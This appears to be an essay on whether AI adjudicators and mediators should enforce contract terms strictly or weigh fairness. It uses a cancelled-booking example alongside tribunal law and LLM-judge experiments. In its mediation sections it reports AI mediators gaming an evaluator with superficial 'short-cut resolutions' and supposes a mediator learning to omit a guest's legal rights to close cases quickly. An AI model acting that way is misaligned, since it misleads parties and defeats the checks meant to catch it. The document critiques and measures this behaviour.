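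On Smith's bounded version, the guest's illness carries less weight. Equity traditionally deals with "fraud, accident, and mistake", and a hospital stay is an accident in the ordinary sense, but that only makes intervention possible. The disproportion between her loss of £900 and the company's loss of £50 is more likely to trigger it. The adjudicator would then ask whether the company was using a term meant to protect it against empty flats to get paid twice. If it was, the guest would get £850. If the company could show that it had disclosed the term clearly and charged less because of it, keeping the money would look like an ordinary part of the bargain, and she would get nothing.

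The guest's case depends more on the flat being relet than on the hospital. If she had cancelled on a whim, an adjudicator who measured fairness by the company's loss would still refund £850. If the flat had stayed empty, the company would have had no windfall, and the bounded version would probably let it keep the £900. Only the broad version could help her then, by making the company share a loss that neither had caused.

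## The case for letting the forum's mandate decide

A third answer is that the adjudicator should find out which test its mandate lays down and apply it, even if it would prefer another. Legislatures and parties have already chosen between strictness and fairness for most forums, and their choices vary from place to place.

The main argument extends Schauer's point about authority. An adjudicator that enforces an unfair term overrides Parliament. Similarly, if the legislature has told a referee to look past strict legal rights, the referee disobeys it by enforcing them for the sake of predictability. The argument from authority therefore supports strict enforcement only where those with authority chose it.

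Forums also differ too much for a single test to suit them all. Two shipping companies with lawyers may want an arbitrator to apply their contract to the letter, because each has priced its risks on that basis. Two neighbours arguing about a fence probably haven't made any such calculation, so they may have less reason to want strict enforcement.

### A tribunal that can look past legal rights

New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal hears small civil claims, and lawyers can't represent the parties. The Disputes Tribunal (2025) reported that it dealt with 13,550 claims worth NZ$116 million in 2024, and its usual work includes disputes over holiday plans. Under section 18(6) of the *Disputes Tribunal Act 1988*, referees must decide by the "substantial merits and justice of the case". They must take the law into account but need not enforce a party's strict legal rights.

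Judges have disagreed about how much freedom this gives referees. *Redistributing Justice*, a law student's dissertation (Kynaston, 1994), compares two cases with essentially the same facts. In each, a driver had falsely told an insurer that he had not been drinking in the six hours before an accident, which gave the insurer a legal right not to pay. Both referees ordered payment anyway, because alcohol hadn't caused either accident. On appeal, one judge overturned the award, reasoning that a decision that disregards the law can't achieve the merits and justice of the case. The other held that he had no power to interfere. Kynaston prefers the second decision, partly because the government had considered and rejected wording that put the law first unless the merits favoured a different outcome.

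The legal scholar Peter Watts read section 18(6) more narrowly. On his reading, a referee may refuse to enforce a legal right but can't give anyone a right that the law doesn't. Kynaston objects that refusing to enforce one side's right already gives the other side an immunity. If the guest with the cancelled booking had not yet paid, Watts would let a referee refuse the company's claim for £900. But she has paid, so she needs an order giving her money back, which his reading would not allow. His reading would therefore help whichever side already held the money.

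In *NZI Insurance New Zealand Ltd v Auckland District Court* (1993), an insurer complained that a referee had got the law of agency wrong. The High Court refused to intervene because it thought it unrealistic to expect referees, who need not be lawyers, to know all the relevant law, though they should have regard to a statute shown to them. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, which can be given every relevant statute. Anyone copying section 18(6) for an AI adjudicator could therefore keep the power to depart knowingly from the law without also tolerating legal mistakes.

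Referees still can't do whatever they like. Spiller (2003), in *Lessons in Adjudication*, surveyed about 900 appeal judgments and drew lessons from the minority of appeals that succeeded. One referee found no conclusive evidence for either side in a dispute over an accountant's bill, and awarded 60% of it on the "merits and justice". The appeal judge said the accountant should have got everything or nothing, depending on whether he had proved the claim. Another referee cut an award because the claimant had been slow to sue, and the appeal succeeded because the referee hadn't mentioned the delay at the hearing. The survey shows that judges expect evidence and reasons even from a tribunal with a very loose test, but not how common such failures are, since Spiller picked them out.

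The tribunal could hear claims of up to NZ$3,000 when it began, and in January 2026 the limit rose from NZ$30,000 to NZ$60,000. Its test has stayed the same, and parties can still appeal only for procedural unfairness that affected the result. In *Big Changes for Small Claims*, two New Zealand lawyers, Wells and Berry-Kilgour (2025), accept that flexibility may work for small, simple claims but find it more troubling at this level, because the loser of a NZ$60,000 case has little way to challenge a bad decision. People tolerate a loose test partly because little is at stake, so a platform that used the test for much larger disputes would need stronger appeals.

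### Similar words, different powers

The New South Wales Civil and Administrative Tribunal has a mandate that looks almost the same. Its governing Act requires it to act according to "equity, good conscience and the substantial merits of the case". But in *Qantas Airways v Gubbins* (1992), the state's Court of Appeal held that similar words in an anti-discrimination statute did not free a tribunal from applying the law. Such words mainly relax procedure. A party to a New South Wales case can also appeal on a question of law without permission, which would make little sense if the tribunal could set the law aside. For consumer claims, another statute requires the tribunal to be satisfied that its orders are fair to all the parties, which gives it some discretion in choosing a remedy.

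The statute for New York City's small claims court is more explicit, requiring the judge to do "substantial justice between the parties according to the rules of substantive law". The judge can ignore most rules of evidence and procedure, so a tenant can prove a repair with a photograph and a handwritten receipt, but a valid contract term still decides the case.

Commercial arbitrators also apply the law by default. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes that many countries have used, lets them decide *ex aequo et bono* (by what is fair and good) "only if the parties have expressly authorized" it. If an arbitrator does so without permission, a court may set the award aside. Even with permission, an arbitrator may not be able to override a harsh term, because the next paragraph requires arbitrators to follow the contract "in all cases", and commentators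 disagree about how the two provisions fit together. England's own Arbitration Act lets parties choose considerations other than law.

These differences can mislead a language model. If a developer pasted the New South Wales wording into an AI adjudicator's instructions, the model might reasonably conclude that it could override a valid contract, but the Court of Appeal's decision suggests otherwise. The instructions have to explain what the words allow the adjudicator to do.

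### The Financial Ombudsman's changing test

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service resolves complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms, and dealt with more than 225,000 in 2024/25. It could hear a complaint that the guest's travel insurer had wrongly refused to cover the cancellation, but not her claim against the letting company.

Ombudsmen at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decide by what is, in their opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". In *Heather Moor & Edgecomb* (2008), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an ombudsman may make an award that a court applying the law would not. The ombudsman must take the law into account first and explain any departure from it.

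The government thinks this leaves too much to the individual ombudsman. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) responds to complaints that the test is too loosely tied to the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under the Financial Services and Markets Bill, an ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly and reasonably if it complied with the applicable FCA rules, according to *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The Treasury says the present test would continue where no FCA rule covers the complaint.

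Lord Sikka objected in the Lords debate that ombudsmen would find for firms that had ticked the right boxes (*Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate*, reproduced by Parallel Parliament). On 7 September 2026, peers voted 144 to 59 against replacing the clause (UK Parliament division record, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The bill had still not become law in early November, when Salem and Borley (2026) discussed it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*.

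The reform would turn a standard into something close to a rule where the FCA's rules are precise, but it would do less where those rules are themselves standards. The Consumer Duty, for instance, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers, so asking whether a firm complied with it is much like asking whether the firm was fair. The government plans to take a power to exclude such rules or treat them differently.

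The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) confirms that ombudsmen judging what is fair consider only the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice, all as they stood at the time of the events. The service had proposed removing good industry practice from the list. Firms generally liked the idea and consumer groups didn't, and the service decided to keep good industry practice until Parliament had dealt with the bill. An AI adjudicator with the same mandate should likewise apply the present test until the law changes and the new one afterwards, whatever the merits of the reform.

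### Writing a mandate for an AI adjudicator

A booking platform that wanted to allow some departures from its terms could give its AI adjudicator instructions like these:

1. Decide under the law that governs the booking, including the law on unfair terms.
2. Depart from a valid term only if the record is wrong about what happened or what the parties agreed, if one side obtained the agreement by deception, or if the company has used the term harshly.
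3. Before deciding, tell both sides which of these grounds might apply and let them respond. Then give reasons that identify the ground, the evidence and how the adjudicator worked out the sum.
4. Send the case to a human if more than £5,000 is at stake, if the decision would rest on harshness, or if important evidence is missing or contradictory.

The grounds in the second instruction come mostly from New Zealand. The Disputes Tribunal Act lets a referee vary or set aside an agreement that is harsh or unconscionable, that somebody obtained by fraud, misrepresentation or mistake, or whose written form doesn't match what the parties agreed. A referee can also act when one side has used a power under an agreement in a harsh or unconscionable way. In New Zealand these are only examples of what a referee can do, because section 18(6) is wider. The platform's list is closed, so the AI would have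 no authority to help a guest whose case was unfair in a way nobody had foreseen.

One way round this is to keep an open-ended ground but let only humans apply it. The Financial Ombudsman Service did something similar with its power to dismiss complaints without deciding them. Besides its specific grounds for dismissal, it has one for "other compelling reasons", which consumer groups worried staff might use as a catch-all. The service kept it, published six examples as guidance, and plans at first to let only senior decision-makers use it. An AI adjudicator could apply the listed grounds itself and pass anything else that looked badly wrong to a human with wider powers.

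The third instruction follows from Spiller's cases, in which referees lost appeals because they relied on points that nobody had been given a chance to answer. It is stricter than the American Arbitration Association's process, where the parties never see the AI's draft. Reasons let someone on appeal check whether the ground was on the list and whether the sum follows from the evidence, though they don't prove how a model reached its answer, since it may have written them to fit that answer. A developer can also check for reliance on an unlisted ground by rerunning the case without the hospital letter, much as Volokh would test for bias. All of this assumes that language models apply the test they are given, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

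Whether to involve a human depends partly on cost. Suppose a human review costs *c*, the dispute is over a sum *L*, and the human's chance of getting the case wrong is lower than the AI's by *d*. The review is worth paying for when *dL* is greater than *c*. If a review costs £50 and the dispute is over £850, the human's error rate has to be about six percentage points lower than the AI's. If the dispute is over a £40 pair of shoes, the same review would cost more than the mistakes it prevented, even if the human were always right.

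That calculation covers only one case, though, and many cases depend on the same question. If 10,000 bookings contain the same no-refund term, a £5,000 legal opinion on whether it is fair costs 50p per booking. Under the UK reform, the ombudsman would similarly have to ask the FCA what an ambiguous FCA rule means, and the answer could settle every complaint that depends on it. Respondents to the Treasury's consultation worried about delay, and some pointed out that firms know the rules better and would be quicker to ask for a referral. A platform could reduce that advantage by having the AI look for ambiguous terms itself.

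If people review only the cases the AI flags, they will miss problems it doesn't notice. The platform should also send them a random sample of unflagged cases. If reviewers disagreed with 20 out of 1,000, the platform could estimate that about 2% of the unflagged decisions were doubtful. Some laws require human involvement regardless of what the platform prefers.

### The booking under two mandates

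Suppose the AI adjudicator first hears the guest's case under a mandate like New York's and applies English substantive law. It can accept a photograph of her hospital wristband as evidence, but her hospital stay doesn't affect the result. As under strict enforcement of the full law, the result depends on whether the no-refund term is fair under section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act*. If it is, she gets nothing, and the AI would exceed its authority by refunding her out of sympathy.

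Under New Zealand's mandate, the same AI would still have to consider the law on unfair terms, but a valid term would no longer end the case. The AI could also ask whether the company acted harshly in exercising its right to keep the money, which depends on what happened after she cancelled. The company knew she was in hospital, relet the flat for £850 and kept the full £900 as well. A court applying section 62 must ignore those facts when it judges the term, while a New Zealand referee could make them the main reason for a refund.

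The AI would have to raise the reletting with the company before relying on it. The company might show that the guest had turned down a refundable rate for the same flat, which would make its conduct look less harsh. If the AI still found for her, an award of £850 would be easy to justify because the company earned that amount from the second booking. Awarding half of it, £425, would need a separate reason. If the flat had stayed empty, harshness would be hard to establish, although section 18(6) is loose enough that a referee could still order a partial refund and explain why the company should share the loss.

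A guest with a valid contract term against her could get £850 under one mandate and nothing under the other, and neither result would be a mistake.

### Consent and who writes the mandate

A guest who didn't read the no-refund term almost certainly didn't read the disputes clause either. If an AI's only authority to decide her case strictly is that she clicked to accept the terms, its mandate has very little justification.

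This is a good objection to mandates that rest on contract alone. It doesn't apply to public mandates such as New Zealand's section 18(6), which bind people whether or not they agree. Private forums can respond by getting better consent. A platform could explain the test in a sentence or two after the dispute has begun, when the guest has a reason to read it, and ask her to choose. It could also copy the Financial Ombudsman, whose final decision binds the firm only if the complainant accepts it. The guest would then be agreeing to a result she had already seen, and the company, which handles hundreds of bookings, can fairly be held to a process it signed up for in advance. Companies would dislike this, since a guest who lost could still go to court. Without this kind of consent, the AI should apply the law in full, including consumer protections, because that is what the guest would have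 if she had agreed to nothing.

A more cynical version of the objection is that the platform, whose income comes from letting companies, could write a mandate telling the AI to enforce its database exactly. The third answer would then amount to mechanical enforcement, with a written mandate to authorise it.

The reply is that a forum's mandate depends on the law behind it. Under section 16 of the Disputes Tribunal Act, a contract term meant to keep disputes away from the tribunal has no effect, with exceptions for settlements and some arbitration agreements. In the UK, a platform can't contract out of the rules on unfair terms. It can promise guests more than the law gives them, but a mandate that gives them less doesn't change their legal entitlement.

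Few people will sue over £850, so a platform could apply an unlawful mandate for years before anyone stopped it. The legal minimum therefore has to be in the AI's instructions, and somebody outside the company has to be able to read them. Software may be easier to supervise than people in this respect, because a regulator can read one set of instructions and run test cases against it, but would find it much harder to inspect the unwritten habits of a hundred claims handlers.

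### When the mandate is vague

The two New Zealand insurance cases are a problem for this approach. The appeal judges had the same statute and the same essential facts but disagreed about whether a referee could make the insurer pay. An AI told to follow the "substantial merits and justice of the case" would have to settle the point they disagreed on, using whatever idea of justice it had picked up in training. An adjudicator that simply weighs fairness faces the same difficulty, and putting the word "fairness" in a statute doesn't remove it.

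Even a vague mandate rules some things out. A New Zealand referee can't ignore a statute that a party has raised, rely on a point that nobody had a chance to answer, or award 60% because the evidence is unclear. The mandate also helps to identify who should resolve what it leaves unclear. When an FCA rule is unclear, the answer should come from the FCA. A platform could likewise refer an unclear instruction to a panel of consumer and business representatives and publish its decision. An AI could then apply that decision to every later case, whereas none of the 66 referees New Zealand had at the end of 2024 was bound by another's decisions. This consistency would also make a bad answer more harmful, so the panel would need to be able to revise its answers.

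How much this matters depends on how often a vague mandate leaves the result open. Kynaston reports that most referees thought the law and the merits seldom conflicted in the cases they heard. That is only their impression from 30 years ago, when claims were much smaller, but it is plausible because most disputes about a fence or a faulty car are mainly about what happened. The guest's case would be one of the harder ones if the no-refund term were valid, because nobody disputes the facts and the law would conflict with the merits.

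## Should an AI mediator protect legal rights?

Many disputes never reach an adjudicator because the parties settle first. Suppose the letting company offers the guest £100, an AI mediator passes on the offer, and she is about to accept. She doesn't know that section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act* might entitle her to £850. The mediator can't impose a result, so it doesn't have to decide whether to enforce the no-refund term, but it does have to decide whether to tell her about section 62.

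### Bargaining over £850

The standard account of how law affects settlements comes from Mnookin and Kornhauser's article on divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979). They pointed out that most divorcing couples divide their money and their time with the children without asking a judge to decide. The law still matters to these couples because what a court would order if talks failed gives each spouse "bargaining chips", and a spouse who knows what that order would be has no reason to accept less.

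Suppose the guest has a 60% chance of winning £850 in court and would otherwise get nothing. Each side would pay its own costs, £80 for her and £120 for the company. Her expected award is 0.6 × £850 = £510, which leaves £430 after costs. The company expects to lose £510 plus its costs, or £630. Any settlement between £430 and £630 is therefore better for both of them than going to court.

If the probability is *p*, the range runs from £850*p* − £80 to £850*p* + £120, so it depends on which adjudicator would hear the case if the talks failed.

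| If the talks fail | Chance of £850 | Least the guest should accept | Most the company should pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An adjudicator always enforces the record | 0 | £0 | £120 |
| A court may strike out the term | 0.6 | £430 | £630 |
| An adjudicator always refunds the reletting income | 1 | £770 | £970 |

The adjudicator's strictness determines the settlement, however kind the mediator is. Even the £120 in the first row is optimistic, because the guest would have to spend £80 on a case she was certain to lose, and the company could refuse to settle, expecting her to drop it. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe a husband who threatens to sue over shares that a court would certainly split equally. His wife can ignore the threat unless she thinks he would lose money out of spite. These sums leave out anything the company might still pay the guest to avoid a bad review.

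The guest will bargain according to what she believes her chance of winning is. She can still go to court if the platform's refund tool turns her down. But if she knows only about the tool, and it always enforces the record, she will bargain as if she had no chance, and £100 will look generous. Learning about section 62 could be worth £330 or more to her.

Her attitude to risk also affects what she will accept. In court, she has a 60% chance of coming away with £770 and a 40% chance of losing £80. If she can't afford that gamble, she might settle for £300, while a company with hundreds of bookings can absorb individual losses and decide based on the average outcome. Mnookin and Kornhauser expected the side more willing to take risks to have the advantage.

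Too much confidence can prevent a settlement. If the guest puts her chance of winning at 0.9, she will want at least £685, but a company that puts it at 0.4 will pay no more than £460. A forecast that both sides trusted, perhaps from a tool like the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, would give them a common figure to bargain from.

The parties can also trade things other than money, and a good mediator looks for such trades. Divorcing parents make them when one cares more about the house and the other about weekends with the children. The company might offer the guest a free week in February that is worth £500 to her and costs it £150 in lost bookings. She would do better than in court, and the company would save hundreds of pounds.

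### Is the mediator responsible for the result?

Susskind argued in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981) that environmental mediators should care whether the agreements they help reach are just. An agreement about a dam or a power station affects people who aren't in the room, including future generations, and it can set a precedent for other disputes. A panel discussion, *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (2012), illustrates the worry with a powerful developer that overpowers an agency meant to protect endangered animals. Susskind accepted that mediators who intervened more forcefully might find it harder to look neutral and keep the parties' trust.

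Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied to Susskind that a mediator's influence comes from being neutral. One of Susskind's examples was a congressman who mediated a dispute over a water project near Denver after publicly backing one side's position. Stulberg thought that parties might hide what they would concede from such a mediator, for fear of weakening their position. He also asked who had authorised mediators to block a deal that every party to the mediation accepted. If mediation couldn't protect the public interest, he said, people should use a different procedure. Stulberg (2012) still defended neutrality in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*.

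The two are closer than this suggests on whether to mention section 62. Stulberg's neutral mediator may need to explain statutes that affect the dispute. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, Stulberg would have the mediator press them on whether it was legal, whether the authorities would overturn it and whether it was in their interests. If they went ahead anyway, the mediator could withdraw. By that standard, an AI mediator can tell both sides about section 62 and remain neutral.

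In this case the information helps only the guest, and the company could object to that, but silence would help the company just as much. The mediator can be even-handed by explaining the law whichever side it favours. If the guest had booked the flat for a business trip, for example, the mediator should tell her that section 62 protects only consumers.

The harder case is a guest who hears all this and still wants the £100. Stulberg would leave the choice to her. Susskind's argument gives some reason to hesitate, because other guests will face the same term. But he was worried about lasting harm to whole communities, and a dispute over a holiday refund is far less serious. She may reasonably prefer £100 today to months of forms. An AI mediator should make sure she knows what she is giving up, then let her accept the offer.

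### Settlements that leave the term in place

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss thought people were far too enthusiastic about settlement in general. In *Against Settlement* (1984), he compares it to plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. He says that in both, people often consent under pressure, and justice may not be done.

Fiss describes three ways a lack of money can lower a settlement. A poorer claimant is less able to work out what the claim is worth, may need the money sooner, and may be unable to pay for a lawsuit. The third applies even if nobody sues. In the bargaining example, the £80 a lawsuit would cost the guest lowers the least she should accept from £510 to £430. If the company could raise her costs to £300 by fighting over every document, that minimum would fall to £210.

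An AI mediator could help with the first problem by explaining the claim for free, but it wouldn't make suing cheaper. Fiss adds that a judge can partly make up for unequal resources, for instance by asking questions that a party failed to ask. Parties who settle privately get neither that help nor the fairness check that section 71 of the *Consumer Rights Act* requires in court.

He also objects that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to resolve disputes, so the parties can settle while "leaving justice undone". If the letting company pays off every guest who complains, no court will rule on the no-refund term, and the company can keep enforcing it against everyone else.

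Supporters of settlement can reply that Fiss was thinking of lawsuits over school segregation, and that most disputes are nothing like those. Fiss expected this reply. He thought cases with very unequal parties, or with a real need for a court's ruling, probably made up most of a modern court's work, and that nobody could reliably pick them out in advance.

Menkel-Meadow (1995), in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, answered that the useful question is when and how to settle, since settlement had already become the norm. But she now agreed with Fiss more than she used to. She had just spent two months mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles, and had found that even these raised public questions, such as how carefully people ought to drive. Like Fiss, she also doubted that anyone could write criteria in advance for which cases should go to which process.

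Fiss's argument is much stronger against settling every dispute about the no-refund term than against settling this one. Without a settlement, the guest would probably give up, so refusing to mediate would do little for her rights. A platform could address part of his objection by publishing anonymised settlements and telling a regulator which terms keep causing disputes.

### Tests of AI mediators

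Whether an AI mediator would give the guest a useful warning is partly an empirical question. Most of the recent experiments measured something else.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators in a simulated dispute. 164 people each played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a novice human mediator recruited online, and the rest had no mediator. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had left each other. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered.

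After the AI mediator sent a message, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators made no significant difference. Another language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's only moderately well. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. When the two sides cared about different things, and so had more to gain from trading, their combined scores tended to be higher with the AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

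Talks broke down in 47% of disputes mediated by the AI, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those mediated by a human. The sample was so small that these differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were also novices, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

These scores reflect what each side wanted and got. They would be the same whether or not the buyer had a legal right to a refund, so they can't show whether anyone gave up a right.

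In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this. They ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, with language models playing the mediator and all the parties. As mediator, the best model cited 30% of the legal provisions identified by human experts when unaided and 36% with a legal search tool.

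A mediator that misses almost two-thirds of the relevant law can't be trusted to warn people about their rights. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. But a party who doesn't know the law won't notice when the mediator omits some of it, so developers should test for omissions before using the system on real disputes.

In 20 of the disputes, legal experts also compared the simulated mediation with one reconstructed by a human expert. They judged the final solutions equally lawful in 19 and preferred the human version in the remaining one. That is reassuring, but a lawful settlement can still be bad. The guest, for example, could lawfully accept £100 for a claim worth several times as much.

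An agreement also doesn't show that the terms are good. When Chen and colleagues told all the simulated parties to put other people's interests first, 97% of the mediations succeeded, compared with 82% when the parties had no such instructions. But the parties' average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 53 out of 100 compared with 55.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem from tests of mediators on simulated disputes drawn from 972 published Chinese cases. A mediator trained for the task reached a resolution in 91% of its test cases. But some mediators reached superficial agreements without dealing with everyone's claims, which Wei and colleagues call "short-cut resolution". Another model decided when a dispute was over, and these mediators exploited its tendency to stop early.

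Wei and colleagues suggest also measuring how much each party's attitude improves during the talks. This makes shortcuts easier to spot, but it wouldn't help our guest, who might feel very positive about her £100 because she had never heard of section 62. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tested language models on online flame wars and had a model score the mediation from 1 to 10.

Neither Hale and Gratch nor the two teams working on Chinese disputes compared what a party accepted with what they could have expected from a court. A researcher could do this by giving simulated guests claims of known value and recording how much of that value they kept. A guest who accepted £100 when the expected award was £510 would have kept about 20%.

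### What the mediator should tell her

A wrong warning can also do harm. Suppose the mediator tells the guest that she has a 60% chance of winning in court, but her real chance is 20%. Going to court is worth £90 to her on average, after costs. If she turns down £300 because of the mediator's figure, she gives up an average of £210. Until someone has checked such predictions against real judgments, the mediator should explain that the term may not bind her, give the main arguments on each side and tell her where to get free advice.

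The mediator should explain the law before she sees an offer, so that she doesn't start out thinking £100 is the going rate. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks to each side privately to prepare them for a negotiation, which would be a natural time to do this. Both sides should get the same explanation, or the company could fairly complain that the mediator was secretly advising its opponent.

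### When the platform runs the mediator

All this assumes that the mediator's owner wants the guest to know her rights. A booking platform may not want that, because its income comes from the companies that let the properties.

Susskind worried about how people could "chastise, sue, or fire" a bad mediator. A guest can't dismiss the platform's software the way the parties to a labour dispute can dismiss their mediator. Susskind thought it best for all parties to share the cost equally, and reported that mediators were uncomfortable taking fees only from those who could afford them.

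Without lying, a biased mediator could quote the 14-day term, suggest £100 and never mention section 62. The platform might not intend this. If its developers rewarded the model for closing cases quickly, the model could learn to leave out anything that made guests hold out for more, much as Wei and colleagues' mediators learned to take short cuts.

A mediator's access to confidential information creates another risk. Hale and Gratch let their mediators see how much each side cared about each issue, which helps in finding trades. But if a platform's mediator knew that the guest would take £430 and the company would pay £630, it could steer every settlement towards £430. The guest would still do as well as she could expect to in court, so she would have little reason to complain. But each guest would get £100 less than if the two sides split the difference at £530, a total loss of £1 million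 over 10,000 disputes.

A reader quoted in Wolters Kluwer's blog post *More on Mediator “Fairness”* had a similar worry about human mediators. The reader could accept that fairness in any one case depends on who is judging, but wondered whether individuals who settle with institutions generally get less than the normal range, and admitted that there was no hard data. A platform would have the data, because its software could record every offer and settlement, and a regulator could demand to see it. The regulator could also run test disputes, some where the law favours the guest and others where it favours the company, and check whether the mediator mentions the law equally often in both.

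## Do language models follow rules or weigh fairness?

Test disputes can show how a model judges as well as how it mediates. Researchers give the same case to people and to language models, change one fact at a time, and see which decisions change. The results bear on three separate abilities: applying a clear rule, balancing that rule against fairness, and deciding when the law leaves the outcome open. A model might do the first reliably but be unable to do the second, and two models that can do both might still disagree on the third.

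### A war crimes appeal

In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn gave judges one of four versions of the case, varying the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. A formalist's decision should depend only on the precedent, while a realist's may also depend on the defendant.

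As legal realism predicts, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unrepentant defendant's conviction, and the precedent had no significant effect. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment with 91 law students, the precedent affected the decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each version of the case 25 times on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. About 91% of the students upheld it, but only about 40% of the judges did.

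GPT-4o was better at ignoring sympathy than at following precedent. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them, and about three-quarters when it favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, but sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, and the precedent stopped making a difference. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the remorseful man's conviction and gave policy reasons for the existing law. Sympathy made a difference only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. By their account, it was then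 more likely to approve the remorseful man's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did. A platform that writes a fairness test into a model's instructions therefore needs to check how those instructions affect its decisions.

Newer models gave mixed results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at one of the two randomness settings tested. Posner and Saran suggest that these models picked up subtle details because they could process the whole case file, while GPT-4o had to work partly from summaries. But GPT-4o summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. It received the documents describing the defendant's character in full, so the summaries probably don't explain the difference.

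Because GPT-4o decided like the students, Posner and Saran conclude that it was probably a worse judge than the professionals. In April 2026, Posner asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people wouldn't want students as judges for their lack of experience in assessing witnesses or running a trial, and an appeal on paper tests neither skill. The judges also made some plain mistakes in their hour with the case. Three of the 31 voted to overturn the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, and GPT-4o never did anything similar. Realists can still argue that human departures from the law are valuable, but the experiment can't show whether the departures in this case were.

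### Whose law applies to a car crash

War crimes appeals are unusual, so a more ordinary dispute gives a better idea of how judges handle rules. Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges a case about a woman badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, suffering and similar losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

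Klerman and Spamann varied three facts:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived when the accident happened.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
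- Personal details, such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs, made either the woman or the driver more sympathetic.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the eight resulting versions 25 times on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. The judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

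| Court | Answer counted as correct | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges did worst when the correct answer was to apply the cap. Only 31% of them applied it, when 46% should have. The case file described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and some judges may have thought it unjust to take away two-thirds of her compensation. Posner and Saran distinguish this aversion to the cap from sympathy, since a judge might think that even an unlikeable victim deserves full compensation. With so few judges, the pattern could also be due to chance.

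The judges appear to have followed Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) more often than South Dakota's standard (22 of 48), as most lawyers would expect. But the two states' laws also differ in content. Wyoming's favours the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota's favours the law of the shared home. A judge who tends to apply the law of the place of the accident would therefore seem to follow Wyoming's law but not South Dakota's, even if she treated rules and standards alike. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need a state with a rule that favours the shared home and one with a standard that favours the place of the accident.

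The South Dakota judges also may not have been wrong. Posner and Saran think the standard lets a court look beyond the shared home. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the driver had rented the car there and the woman had her medical treatment there. If the standard allows that, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows that it gave the same answer to an arguable question 100 times, not necessarily that the answer was right. Its advantage is clearer in Wyoming, but only 13 judges heard the case there.

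Discretion doesn't explain all the judges' answers, however. Of the 26 South Dakota decisions that counted as wrong, 14 relied on where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit, although the legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of the 21 wrong decisions that Posner and Saran examined. GPT-5 never made it, which is better evidence of progress than the main comparison with the judges.

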